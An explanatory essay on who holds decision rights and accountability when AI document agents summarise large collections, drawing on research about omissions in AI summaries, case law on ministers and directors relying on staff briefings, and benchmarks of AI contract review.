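# Who decides, and who answers for it, when AI agents summarise large document collections

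## What a document agent does and which decisions people keep

A document agent is an AI system that searches, reads, extracts from and summarises a collection of documents over many steps, sometimes passing parts of the work to sub-agents. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text in reply to a request. Organisations use such agents on contracts, case files, interview transcripts and business records, and a person then makes a decision based on the output. Hospitals do the same with patients' notes. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) lists summarising tools at Stanford and Penn Medicine and one from Epic, which sells record systems to hospitals. The source record is the original contract, transcript or file. The reviewer is the person who checks the agent's output, decides on it, or does both.

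People use document agents to save time. If a property lawyer needs half an hour to read a lease, reading 2,000 leases takes 1,000 hours, while reading a report on all of them takes an afternoon. The report's reader depends on a long series of choices about what to search, what to keep and what to put first. A manager made some of these choices, a software engineer made others months earlier, and some were not deliberate.

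### From the scanned page to the report

Suppose a firm rents 2,000 shops and offices and asks a document agent which of the leases it can end early. Many older leases exist only as scans, so a typical system starts with text recognition, which converts the image of each page into characters. Where a figure is smudged, the software may guess, leave a gap or send the page to a person, and someone has to choose which. A wrong guess can turn a notice period of six months into eight. A gap can lead to an omission, meaning a fact that matters to the decision and is in the source record but not in the summary.

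Next, the software splits each lease into passages, because 2,000 leases are far more text than a model can take in at once. Whoever configures the software chooses how long the passages are and where the cuts fall. For example, clause 24 might give the tenant a right to leave, while a schedule forty pages later makes that right conditional on fully paid rent. If the two end up in different passages, the right can appear in the report without its condition.

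The agent then searches the passages for those relevant to the question. This step requires choosing search terms and how many results to keep. English leases often call the right to end a lease early a "break clause", but some call it an "option to determine", and a search for only the first phrase misses a lease that uses the second. Lawyers in large lawsuits estimate how much a search misses by measuring recall, the share of all relevant items that it finds.

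Extraction turns each passage into table entries, such as the date from which the tenant can leave, the notice period and the party who holds the right. The system has to choose a category for each clause and can choose the wrong one, for example by putting a right that belongs only to the landlord in the tenant's column. AI systems also get figures wrong. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), an evaluation of AI summaries of clinical trials, a single annotator scored 51 examples on a scale from one to three. Factual accuracy averaged only 2.29 because the summaries often gave numerical results imprecisely or wrongly.

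When the material is too long for one pass, the agent summarises in layers. *TreeReader* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reading tool for academic papers in which OpenAI's GPT-4o summarises the paragraphs, then works up through the paper, writing each section's summary from the summaries of its parts. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because models tend to overlook details in long inputs. They also had the model attach a source reference to each key point so that readers could check it.

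Summarising summaries also loses details. A lease might say "the tenant may leave on six months' notice if it has paid all rent and emptied the premises". The first summary shortens this to "the tenant may leave on six months' notice", and the next to "the tenant can leave early". Each version is a fair shortening of the one before, but a firm that acts on the last one may serve an invalid notice.

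Newer models can take in a whole book at once, which reduces the need for layers but does not guarantee a complete summary. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, gave two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full text of 25 classics. Some of Gemini's summaries of the *Divine Comedy* were incomplete although they were under the output limit. The full text usually gave the better summary, but for a few books the two models, which also did the scoring, rated summaries written from memory as more complete.

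A model's memory of its training data is one possible cause of fabrications, which are statements in the summary that the source record does not support. The usual wording of leases appears many times in training data, so a clause that most leases contain may appear in the summary of one that lacks it. Fu and colleagues did not test contracts, so how often this happens with leases is an open question.

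Finally, the agent writes the report, ordering the results and giving some more space than others. If it ranks the leases by annual rent, the ones that cost most to leave may appear at the top. Even when every row is correct, the report can mislead the reader through an error of changed emphasis.

A document agent may give the reviewer an extract, a summary, a flag or a recommendation, and these leave the reviewer different amounts of work. An extract copies a passage word for word, so the reviewer still has to interpret it. A summary restates the passage and leaves some of it out. A flag marks a lease as meeting a criterion, such as "tenant can end early", and so applies somebody's definition of that criterion. A recommendation proposes an action, such as "serve notice on these 40", and so also relies on a judgement about what the firm is trying to achieve. Reports often mix these on one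 page, and a hurried reader can mistake a flag for something the lease itself states.

### Why an omission is harder to see than a fabrication

Suppose the agent flags 300 of the 2,000 leases. A reviewer who distrusts the flags can read those 300 in 150 hours and find the ones that give the firm no right to leave. To find the leases that the agent missed, the reviewer would have to read the other 1,700, which would take 850 hours, and the report gives no reason to open any of them.

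Source citations, which link a statement to the passage it is based on, let a reviewer check a fabricated sentence on its own. For omissions, Lin and colleagues write, there is "no fixed set of claims to verify". Someone has to go through the source record, decide which facts matter, and check whether the summary includes them.

Automated checkers have the same difficulty. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes on medical consultations. Each pair contained a clean note and a copy with one error, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. A second model read the consultation transcript and scored the notes. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that the flawed copy always scored lower, eight checker designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones.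 Results improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, and they conclude that the gap is a property of machine checkers. That is a fair reading for a single consultation, which a physician can hold in mind, but it is less reassuring for 2,000 leases, because the report is meant to save people from reading them.

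Software can point people to likely gaps in a summary, but it helps less as documents get longer. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study of 75 reviews by clinicians. The clinicians caught 50.4% of omissions unaided and 79.0% when software highlighted source sentences that the summary had probably missed, with no extra review time. The researchers set the software to leave at most 15% of omissions unhighlighted on average. To do so, it highlighted 29% of the sentences in consultation transcripts but 66% in the notes behind hospital discharges, too many to save a reviewer much reading.

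It is also not obvious which missing facts count as omissions. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same details, agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.177 (0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). With a written rubric, kappa rose to 0.662, although that run used a different pair of models and different details. Whoever writes the rubric decides much of what counts as an omission.

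### How faithful current summaries are

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The material included very long documents and European Union legal texts in 24 languages. Crowd workers who did not know the origin of each summary ranked the human one above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the material. Human summaries scored modestly higher on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than people on coherence, so a reviewer who judges a summary by how well it reads is judging the quality on which these models do best.

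Fabrication seems to be a shrinking problem for the newest models, at least in one narrow test. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, which the industry site AIMultiple updated in August 2026, asked models for a figure that was not in the long document they had been given. Claude Fable 5, run as an agent, avoided inventing one every time, GPT-5.5 in 98.1% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 81.4%, so the choice of model still matters a great deal. The test does not measure omissions.

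Counts from hospitals suggest that omissions are more common than unsupported statements in AI summaries. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI summaries of patients' charts, in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 unsupported statements. The difference was smaller in an evaluation of emergency-department summaries by the older GPT-4, where 47% of summaries had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements. In Lin and colleagues' own study of 25 hospital stays, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per Gemini 2.5 Pro summary.

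Length probably explains part of the difference between such counts. Bedi and colleagues measured both errors sentence by sentence on texts of very different lengths. The omission rate was 9.3% for radiology findings, which averaged 8 sentences, and 61.0% for the notes summarised for hospital discharges, which averaged 359. The rate of unsupported statements rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%. The summariser was Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The increase in omissions with length is more likely to hold, because a summary that compresses its source tenfold has to leave most of it out. None of these studies used leases.

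### Who decides what

A decision right is the recognised power to make a particular choice. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain why large companies survive although the people who run them do not bear most of the financial consequences. They divided a decision into four steps:

- initiation, in which somebody draws up a proposal
- ratification, in which somebody chooses which proposals go ahead
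- implementation, in which somebody carries them out
- monitoring, in which somebody measures how well the people responsible performed and rewards them accordingly

The same people usually initiate and implement a decision. Fama and Jensen call these two steps decision management, while ratification and monitoring make up decision control. They argue that such companies survive partly because no individual has exclusive management and control of the same decision.

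Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An agent that only reports on leases automates the first two stages, and one that also ranks recommendations partly automates the third. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and the lease example supports this.

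The table assumes a property director who asks the question and a property team that normally writes to landlords.

| Choice | Step in Fama and Jensen | Agent that only reports | Agent that also acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the question | Initiation | Director | Director |
| Pick the files | Initiation | Property team picks the folders, agent picks the passages | The same |
| Define "early" | Initiation | Agent, unless the director defines it | The same |
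| Rank the results | Initiation | Agent | Agent |
| Approve | Ratification | Director, usually lease by lease | Director, perhaps once for a whole batch or by a rule set in advance |
| Send the notices | Implementation | Property team | Agent |
| Check the outcome | Monitoring | Director, with the team's files | Director, with the agent's log |

People at the firm may not notice that "early" needs a definition. It could mean any time before the lease expires, or within this financial year. It could also include leases that the firm can leave only by paying a penalty. Each definition produces a different list. If the director does not choose one, the vendor's instructions or the model's defaults determine which is used, and the report may not show that there was a choice.

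Moving the agent from reporting to drafting and sending notices removes a check that the firm never planned. When the property team writes a notice, someone opens the lease to copy the landlord's address and the clause number, and may notice the condition about unpaid rent. When the agent does this work, approval is the last point at which a person can stop an error, and a notice is hard to take back once the landlord has it.

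The director still has the official right to decide, but she may not control the decision in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Aghion and Tirole argue that a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she holds back when he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart. If she is poorly informed, she does best to approve his proposal, because an alternative she chooses without enough information may be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

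Overload and urgency both make people more likely to accept a document that someone else prepared. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors and outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only when the document arrives and usually have to accept it.

In Aghion and Tirole's theory, the subordinate has preferences of his own and may steer towards the project he likes. Real authority can shift to a document agent even if it has no preferences, because the director's only information about the leases is the report. She takes over its omissions and its definition of "early" together with its findings. Aghion and Tirole also distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify without effort or expense, from soft information, which she can treat only as a suggestion. Source citations bring the report's statements closer to hard information, but they don't cover what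 it omits, and following 300 links takes time.

Approval without checking can therefore be a sensible response to overload. Automation bias, by contrast, is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than other evidence, including one's own reading. A director shows this bias if she reads in the lease that only the landlord can end it but accepts the agent's flag anyway. Over-reliance means accepting, for any reason, a wrong output that a reasonable check would have caught. How much checking is reasonable depends on how often the agent errs and how serious its errors are, a trade-off that economists have modelled formally.

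Besides producing a list, 1,000 hours of reading would have shown people problems in the leases that nobody had asked about, and taught them enough to tell a good summary from a bad one. If the firm saves time because people read less, it could replace that reading with a random sample of the 1,700 leases without a flag, source citations that somebody opens, a second system that checks the first, or just a signature at the bottom of the report.

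## Ministers and directors who decided on summaries written by staff

Ministers and company directors signed decisions based on other people's summaries long before document agents existed, and some of the people who lost out went to court. Judges had to decide how much the person who signs needs to know, and what follows when staff leave something out. None of the courts discussed here expected a minister or director to read every page, but they set different limits on relying on a summary.

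### Whether the person who decides has to read the evidence

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates for the firms that bought and sold livestock for clients at the Kansas City stockyards. The law required him to give them a "full hearing" first. The firms brought fifty lawsuits alleging that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from talking to his own employees. A lower court struck out these allegations. In *Morgan v. United States*, which dealt with the lawsuits together, Chief Justice Hughes (1936) wrote that "the one who decides must hear", and the Supreme Court let the firms try to prove the allegations.

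The Secretary can hear a case in this sense without sitting through the testimony. An examiner may collect the evidence, and competent subordinates may sift and analyse it, but the Secretary must then consider the evidence that justifies his order.

The Secretary later testified that he had dipped into thousands of pages of testimony to get their drift, read the firms' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument, and discussed the draft findings with the staff who wrote them. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the order in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), though not because he had only dipped into the testimony. The staff who drafted the findings had also argued the government's side, and the firms first saw the findings when they received the final order, so they had no chance to contest the document he relied on.

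The firms' lawyers had argued that subordinates should go further and, where the evidence supported more than one inference, present both sides and leave the choice to the Secretary. The court decided the case without adopting that standard, but the standard describes well what a summary must do if its reader is to make the decision.

In 1939 the Secretary issued new rates for the period in dispute. A lower court still held the money the firms had charged above the 1933 rates, and the government asked it to distribute that money under the new order. The firms contested the order, and their lawyers questioned the Secretary in court about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) that he "should never have been subjected to this examination". Justice Frankfurter compared it to questioning a judge about how he reached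 a judgment, which he said would destroy judicial responsibility.

Under these decisions, the Secretary must consider the evidence, but outsiders can seldom enforce that duty because courts will not normally ask him whether he did. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed such questions in some circumstances, for example after a strong showing of bad faith.

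English law lets ministers leave whole decisions to their staff. During the Second World War, an official at the Ministry of Works requisitioned a factory from the food company Carltona. The company objected that the minister had never considered the matter himself. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, said ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them" (quoted in FTB Chambers' *Government Powers*, 2020). The official's decision therefore counts as the minister's own. Lord Greene added that the minister answers for it to Parliament, and would also have to answer there for giving an important matter to someone too junior.

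Ministers must still exercise some powers personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed the Irish politician Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider the detention order himself and a more junior minister had signed it.

### The uranium deposit missing from the summary

*Carltona* covers decisions taken by an official, whereas a 1986 Australian case concerned a minister who made the decision himself, relying on a summary from his department. The disputed land was in the Alligator Rivers Region of the Northern Territory, which has the country's richest uranium deposits and was the subject of two Aboriginal land claims.

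In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (Wentworth, 1986), a commissioner held a public inquiry into whether an area of land had traditional Aboriginal owners, then advised the Minister for Aboriginal Affairs whether to grant it. The commissioner also had to comment on the detriment, or harm, that a grant might cause other people.

Peko-Wallsend, a mining company, and its partners had found a valuable deposit called Ranger 68. Peko's witness gave the inquiry vague answers suggesting that the deposit was in the middle of the exploration area. It was actually in the far eastern corner, on land that the commissioner recommended granting. He concluded that the grant would do the mining companies limited harm because it covered only their eastern prospects. But the grant would be disastrous for Peko, because the land's new owners could veto further mining there.

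When the report came out in July 1981, Peko told the minister where the Ranger 68 deposit really was and asked him to leave it out of the grant. The minister postponed his decision on the blocks of land concerned. Peko wrote to his successor too. The government changed in March 1983, and a third minister, Clyde Holding, received a departmental summary of the claims awaiting a decision. Holding approved the grant on the basis of that summary, which contained nothing about the deposit or Peko's letters.

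In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others*, all five judges of the High Court of Australia ruled against the minister. The court accepted that a minister "cannot be expected to read for himself all the relevant papers". He can rely on a summary that leaves out insignificant facts. But if he relies entirely on a summary that lacks a material fact he is bound to consider, he has failed to consider that fact and his decision is unlawful.

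The test therefore depends on which facts a minister is bound to consider. Justice Mason determined this from the subject matter, scope and purpose of the statute. Parliament had required the commissioner to comment on detriment, so it must have wanted the minister to consider it, using the most current information available to him. The facts must also be important enough that overlooking them could have changed the decision. Justice Brennan called them "the salient facts which give shape and substance to the matter".

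This partly solves the problem Fox and colleagues encountered when two models differed on which missing details mattered. In *Peko-Wallsend* a statute supplied the rubric, but a firm asking which leases it can end early has to write its own rubric because it has no statute to consult.

Peko won because Holding had not known about the Ranger 68 deposit when he made his decision. The court did not tell him how much weight to give the deposit. He could have read about it and granted the land anyway, because judges reviewing a decision do not normally substitute their own view of the merits.

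Holding's ignorance was no defence. Chief Justice Gibbs and Justice Brennan treated him as knowing what his department knew, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. Brennan reasoned that a department's job includes analysing material and summarising it for the minister. If it fails to draw his attention to a salient fact that the law requires him to consider, he cannot save the decision by saying he was not told. Peko did not have to prove that the official who wrote the summary was careless.

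Peko had never given an adequate reason for keeping the location from the inquiry, and Brennan also thought that Holding could have refused to consider the late information on that ground. Holding did not know there was anything to refuse, so whoever wrote the summary had taken that choice away from him, perhaps without realising it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the minister kept formal authority over the grant but lost real authority over part of it.

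The omission hurt the Aboriginal claimants as well as the minister. They had done nothing wrong, but they lost the grant of the disputed blocks when Peko got the decision set aside. Peko's own witness had caused much of the confusion.

### What a minister has to be told

The English Court of Appeal drew on *Peko-Wallsend* in a 2005 case about the UK government's ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy for anxiety. One minister had signed an order against selling it as a medicine, and another had signed regulations against using it in food. The trade association for health stores argued that the ministers had not known a relevant fact, which was that Professor Ernst, a leading authority, opposed the ban. He had published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, in support of his view.

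The department replied that its officials knew about Ernst and that the law treats officials' knowledge as the minister's. The lower court agreed, but the Court of Appeal did not, according to Casemine's case summary, *National Association of Health Stores & Anor v. Department of Health*. Officials can decide in a minister's name under *Carltona*, but a minister who takes the decision himself must know, or be told, enough to take everything legally relevant into account.

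Here the department relied on its own knowledge to defend the minister's decision, whereas in *Peko-Wallsend* the department's knowledge had counted against the minister. Had that argument succeeded, officials could have left any fact they knew out of a briefing without affecting the decision's validity.

The judges still upheld the ban, because the minister who signed the medicines order knew that Ernst disagreed and had seen a summary of his objections. The minister did not need to see the meta-analysis itself. A short and accurate account of the opposing view can therefore satisfy the law. The judges expressed concern about relying on secondary evidence themselves, since they had to assess the briefing from a summary of it, as both sides had agreed.

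Australian and English courts may differ on what a department knows. The Australian judges counted material in the department's possession. The English court, relying on *Best v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1997), counted only what the responsible officials knew and had considered. The difference matters when a document agent has processed a file that no official has opened. The department probably still knows what is in the file under the Australian approach, but may not under the English one. None of these judges had to decide such a case.

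In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Federal Court of Australia set aside a minister's ban on building a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. The law required the minister to consider the representations that people had sent in. Some came in envelopes that Aboriginal women had marked for women only, so a female adviser read them and he did not. The court accepted that staff can help a minister with a large volume of representations, but said he must engage with what they contain, and the contents of these envelopes had never reached him.

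In another case recorded by the law library Jade, a working party of Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council decided, without announcing it, to exclude some material that fell within its terms of reference. It therefore never considered parts of the submissions it received, and the court found that it had breached its duty to have regard to them. Someone who sets a document agent's search filter can make the same mistake, which is likely to be harder to discover because nobody records the choice of filter in minutes.

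### Directors who relied on their officers

A court that finds fault with a minister's decision usually sets it aside, while a company director may have to pay damages. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, gives directors some protection. Section 141(e) of its corporation statute lets them rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers, employees and board committees, and on outside experts whom the company has selected with reasonable care.

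*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) tested that protection. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, arranged to sell it for $55 a share when it was trading at about $38. The board approved the sale in September 1980 after a two-hour meeting. Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes, and the directors had no written summary of the terms and no chance to study the merger agreement. The finance chief, Donald Romans, told them that $55 was at the low end of a fair range. No director asked to see his figures or find out why the price was at the low end.

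The Delaware Supreme Court found, by three votes to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent. An oral presentation can count as a report under section 141(e), but directors have to rely on it in good faith and not blindly. Van Gorkom did not know the main provisions of the agreement he was describing, and Romans had worked out whether a buyer could finance the purchase, not what the company was worth. The dissenting judges thought that experienced directors who knew the business well could fairly decide based on what they had heard. The case settled for about $23.5 million. In 1986 Delaware allowed companies to release their directors from paying damages for carelessness, so the decision now matters more as a standard of conduct than as a financial risk to directors.

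The directors in *ASIC v Healey* (2011) had far more documents and better-qualified help. ASIC, Australia's companies regulator, sued the directors of the Centro shopping-centre group over its 2007 accounts. Two Centro companies' accounts listed debt due within a year as long-term, about A$1.5 billion in one case and A$500 million in the other. The accounts also left out large guarantees the group had given after the financial year ended. Management had prepared the accounts, and the auditors, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had missed the errors.

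The directors said that they had relied on these people and that the board papers were too long and complex for them to spot the mistake. Justice Middleton accepted that they were honest and capable but found that they had breached their duties. They had to read the accounts, understand them and compare them with what they already knew, and they knew, or should have known, when the debts fell due. He rejected the volume of papers as an excuse, because a board controls what it receives and can ask for less or take more time. Most of them, the non-executive directors, received no penalty beyond the court's declaration that they had broken the law.

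Relying on a summary failed in Trans Union because the directors relied on people who did not know the answer. It failed in Centro because the law expects directors to check the matter in question for themselves, even if the people they rely on should know the answer. A property director who approves a list of leases is in a better position than Centro's board if the list is routine, but in much the same position if a mistake could ruin the company.

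### Which rules still work when software writes the summary

The rule in *Peko-Wallsend* is the easiest to apply to a document agent, because it depends on what the minister knew, not on who wrote the summary. If an agent leaves out a fact that the statute requires the minister to consider, the decision can be challenged in the same way. Showing that the agent has high recall on average would do little to help the department, just as showing that his officials were usually careful would have done little to help Holding. The rule from the kava-kava case, that ministers must be told enough, applies in the same way. Barristers have since given an opinion on AI summaries of asylum interviews at the UK Home Office.

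*Carltona* is harder to extend to software, because software doesn't hold a post as an official does. The minister can question or remove an official, and Parliament can ask her why she trusted him with the work. A department can argue that the accountable person is the official who chose and configured the agent. That is reasonable for choices the official made, but less convincing for a choice nobody noticed, such as how the agent interprets "early" when it searches 2,000 leases.

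In the Australian tax case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an official entered details into a template and sent the resulting letter without checking it. The letter appeared to release a taxpayer from interest charges. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had not decided to release the taxpayer, because a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of "decision" has to keep up with automation. On the majority's view, an agent's recommendation becomes a decision only when a person has reached a conclusion about it.

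Delaware's protection for directors covers reliance on officers, employees, committees and experts, and a document agent is none of these. Directors could argue that the agent's report is a company record, or that they relied on the employee who presented it. The second argument seems stronger, but only if the employee has checked the report against the leases. Otherwise he is describing documents whose contents he doesn't know, as Van Gorkom did.

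In the company cases, the courts also assumed that the author of a report can answer questions. Trans Union's directors could have learned a great deal by asking Romans what his study was for. A reviewer can question a document agent too and will get an answer within seconds, but that answer is newly generated text and may not explain why the agent passed over a clause. Staff can also object unprompted. In the *Morgan* litigation, an official who read the proposed order sent the Secretary a memorandum urging points in the firms' favour, though the Secretary disregarded it. A document agent will report contrary evidence unprompted only if its designers have built it to do so.

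Frankfurter's 1941 refusal to let lawyers question the Secretary rests on his assumption that the office-holder is a person of conscience and intellectual discipline. That assumption gives no reason to trust the software. Many document agents keep logs of which passages they retrieved and which citations the reviewer opened. A court could examine such a log without asking anyone about their thoughts, so the decision may give less practical protection to an official who barely looked at the sources.

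Legal scholars began applying these doctrines to automated systems before document agents existed, and they disagree about how much the law has to change. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argues that US rules on delegation leave agencies room to use machine learning, because people still specify the goal an algorithm pursues and an algorithm has no private interests that might corrupt its advice. *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* (Oswald, 2018) makes a similar argument about English law, where long-standing rules on official discretion can guide the use of algorithms if judges interpret them for the new setting.

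In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argues that automation can deprive a hearing of substance, because officials defer to the system and the people affected can't find out how it reached its result. Her proposals include audit trails and requiring hearing officers to explain in detail how far they relied on the system's output.

Coglianese and Lehr's argument is strongest for predictions, which an agency can compare with what later happened. An agency can't check a summary this way, because nobody discovers that a clause is missing until someone opens the lease. Citron's duty to explain fits summaries better, because a reviewer who has to write down which source records she opened, and why she trusted the agent on the rest, cannot easily approve a list she has not checked.

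## Lawyers reviewing contracts with AI

A lawyer reviewing contracts for a client is less free than a minister to rely on a summary, because professional rules require her to work competently and supervise whoever helps her. Researchers and software companies have also measured how many clauses lawyers and AI systems miss, which nobody did for the staff who briefed ministers in the court cases.

### What the lawyers look for

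Before one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers read the target's contracts to find terms that could make the business worth less after the sale. The seller puts the documents in a data room, usually an online folder. *ContractEval* (2025), a test of 19 language models, covers 41 categories of risk that lawyers commonly check, including these:

- A change-of-control clause lets the other party end the contract if the company's ownership changes.
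- A termination clause sets out when else a party may leave. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (2025), a test of legal search software, distinguishes termination for breach, for insolvency and "for convenience", which means for any reason.
- A liability cap limits what one party has to pay the other if something goes wrong.

If a buyer learns before the sale that the target's largest customer can leave, it may ask the customer for its consent, offer a lower price or abandon the purchase. After the sale, the buyer has far fewer options.

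An in-house legal team looks for similar clauses before its company signs a contract. Many teams keep a playbook of the terms they will accept. Under a supplier's playbook, its lawyers might ask for a liability cap of one year's fees, accept two years' fees if the customer insists, and refer anything higher to the head of the legal department. A document agent compares each clause with the playbook, reports the differences and suggests new wording.

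The playbook's escalation rules determine how much of this reaches a lawyer. Vaquill AI, a software vendor, gives an example for non-disclosure agreements, in which companies promise to keep each other's information secret. If an agreement matches the playbook in every respect, the company signs it the same day without a lawyer seeing it. If the terms are unusual but not dangerous, one lawyer reads the flagged clauses. Only an agreement with a serious risk, such as unlimited liability, gets a full review. Whoever wrote the playbook has in effect approved the matching agreements in advance or, in Fama and Jensen's terms, ratified a rule instead of a contract. If the agent misreads a clause and wrongly treats an agreement as a match, no lawyer checks it before the company signs.

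### How an agent works through a data room

*From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, a system that the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the law firm GÖRG are building for company purchases. LEXI first sorts each document into one or more of 72 types, and a lawyer can correct the result. The type determines which questions the model must answer about the document. For each question, the model returns an answer, an explanation and the passage it relied on, and labels the answer as copied, inferred or not found. Software searches the original document for that passage and highlights it only if it is there. A lawyer then confirms or corrects the answer and adds a risk rating. The system drafts its report only from findings that a lawyer has reviewed.

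These checks catch fabrications better than omissions, and sorting a document into the wrong type can cause an omission. When the model proposes a single clear type, LEXI can apply it directly, and that type determines which questions LEXI runs on the document. If LEXI files a supply agreement under insurance, it may never look for a change-of-control clause.

Hübers and colleagues tested the sorting on 149 documents from two real purchases. GPT-5.4, when allowed to reason before answering, ranked the correct type first for 98.1% of documents in one data room and 95.2% in the other. At those rates, it would rank the wrong type first for 38 to 96 of every 2,000 documents. An expert checked 41 extracted answers and found them all correct, but the researchers say this sample is too small for a reliable estimate. A system that got 7% of answers wrong would still get all 41 right about one time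 in twenty. The researchers have not yet formally tested the report stage or measured whether lawyers save time.

### Tests of AI working alone

*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) is an early study by employees of Onit, which sells legal software. Junior lawyers, outsourced reviewers and six models each checked ten real procurement contracts against a playbook. For every item, they decided whether the contract met the standard and located the relevant clause. The majority view of a group of senior lawyers served as the correct answer.

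The table shows how well some of them identified legal issues. Precision is the share of flagged issues that the senior lawyers also saw as issues.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Minutes per contract | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 87.6% | 84.5% | 56 | $74.26 |
| Outsourced reviewers | 93.3% | 82.3% | 201 | $36.85 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 83.5% | 91.0% | 4.7 | $0.25 |
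| GPT-4, older 32k version | 95.8% | 72.3% | 2.1 | $1.24 |

The newer GPT-4 missed fewer issues than the people but raised more false alarms. The older version did the opposite, so a firm that switches models can unintentionally change how many issues it misses. All the reviewers were worse at locating the clause than at spotting the issue. The newer GPT-4 found 57.5% of the relevant passages and the junior lawyers found 54.2%. The model's times and costs don't include a lawyer checking its work. The senior lawyers agreed with one another less than the junior lawyers did, so the answer key involved some judgement.

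In February 2025, the *Vals Legal AI Report* from Vals AI compared four commercial legal products with lawyers who worked without AI and did not know they were part of a study. The lawyers scored 71.1% at extracting information from documents, and the products scored between 64.0% and 75.1%. The products did better at answering questions about a document, scoring between 72.7% and 94.8% against the lawyers' 70.1%. The lawyers were clearly better at marking up contracts, scoring 79.7%, while neither of the two products tested exceeded 65%. The lawyers took nearly 39 minutes per answer on average, and the products took between 29 seconds and about six minutes.

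For one extraction question, the products had to find all text about disclaimers of warranties, which appeared in three separate clauses. Every product found at least one clause, but none found all three. A lawyer who was shown only one clause would find it correctly quoted and might not look for the others. An AI model scored most of the answers, and vendors could withdraw their products before publication, as LexisNexis did for several tasks, so the results may make the remaining products look better than they are.

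Vals AI's *VLAIR*, the October 2025 follow-up, tested legal research rather than contract review. Three legal AI products and ChatGPT scored 74% to 78%, while the lawyers scored 69%.

The AI-only tests of 2026 cover newer models but reveal little about missed clauses. *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don't* (Lewis, 2026), by the chief executive of the vendor LegalOn, describes 3,282 comparisons the company ran involving 11 models. In each, an AI judge chose the better of two reviews, one by LegalOn and one by a general-purpose model. These choices do not show how many clauses both reviews missed. *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports a test of legal agents on 1,251 benchmark matters. It estimates that a matter takes the agent about ten minutes and a lawyer 12.6 hours, but nobody timed either, and neither figure includes time spent reviewing the agent's work. The paper still classes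 the system as a draft assistant.

### Experiments with people who used AI

A law firm needs to know how well its lawyers perform with AI, but experiments on that question have mostly used law students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The AI made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

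Newer tools did better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial first released in 2025. Students completed six tasks using no AI, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources it retrieves. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, 127 students took part. The vendors gave them free access but did not fund the research. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. The tools did especially well on complex tasks such as drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints, which are very different from searching 2,000 contracts for one clause.

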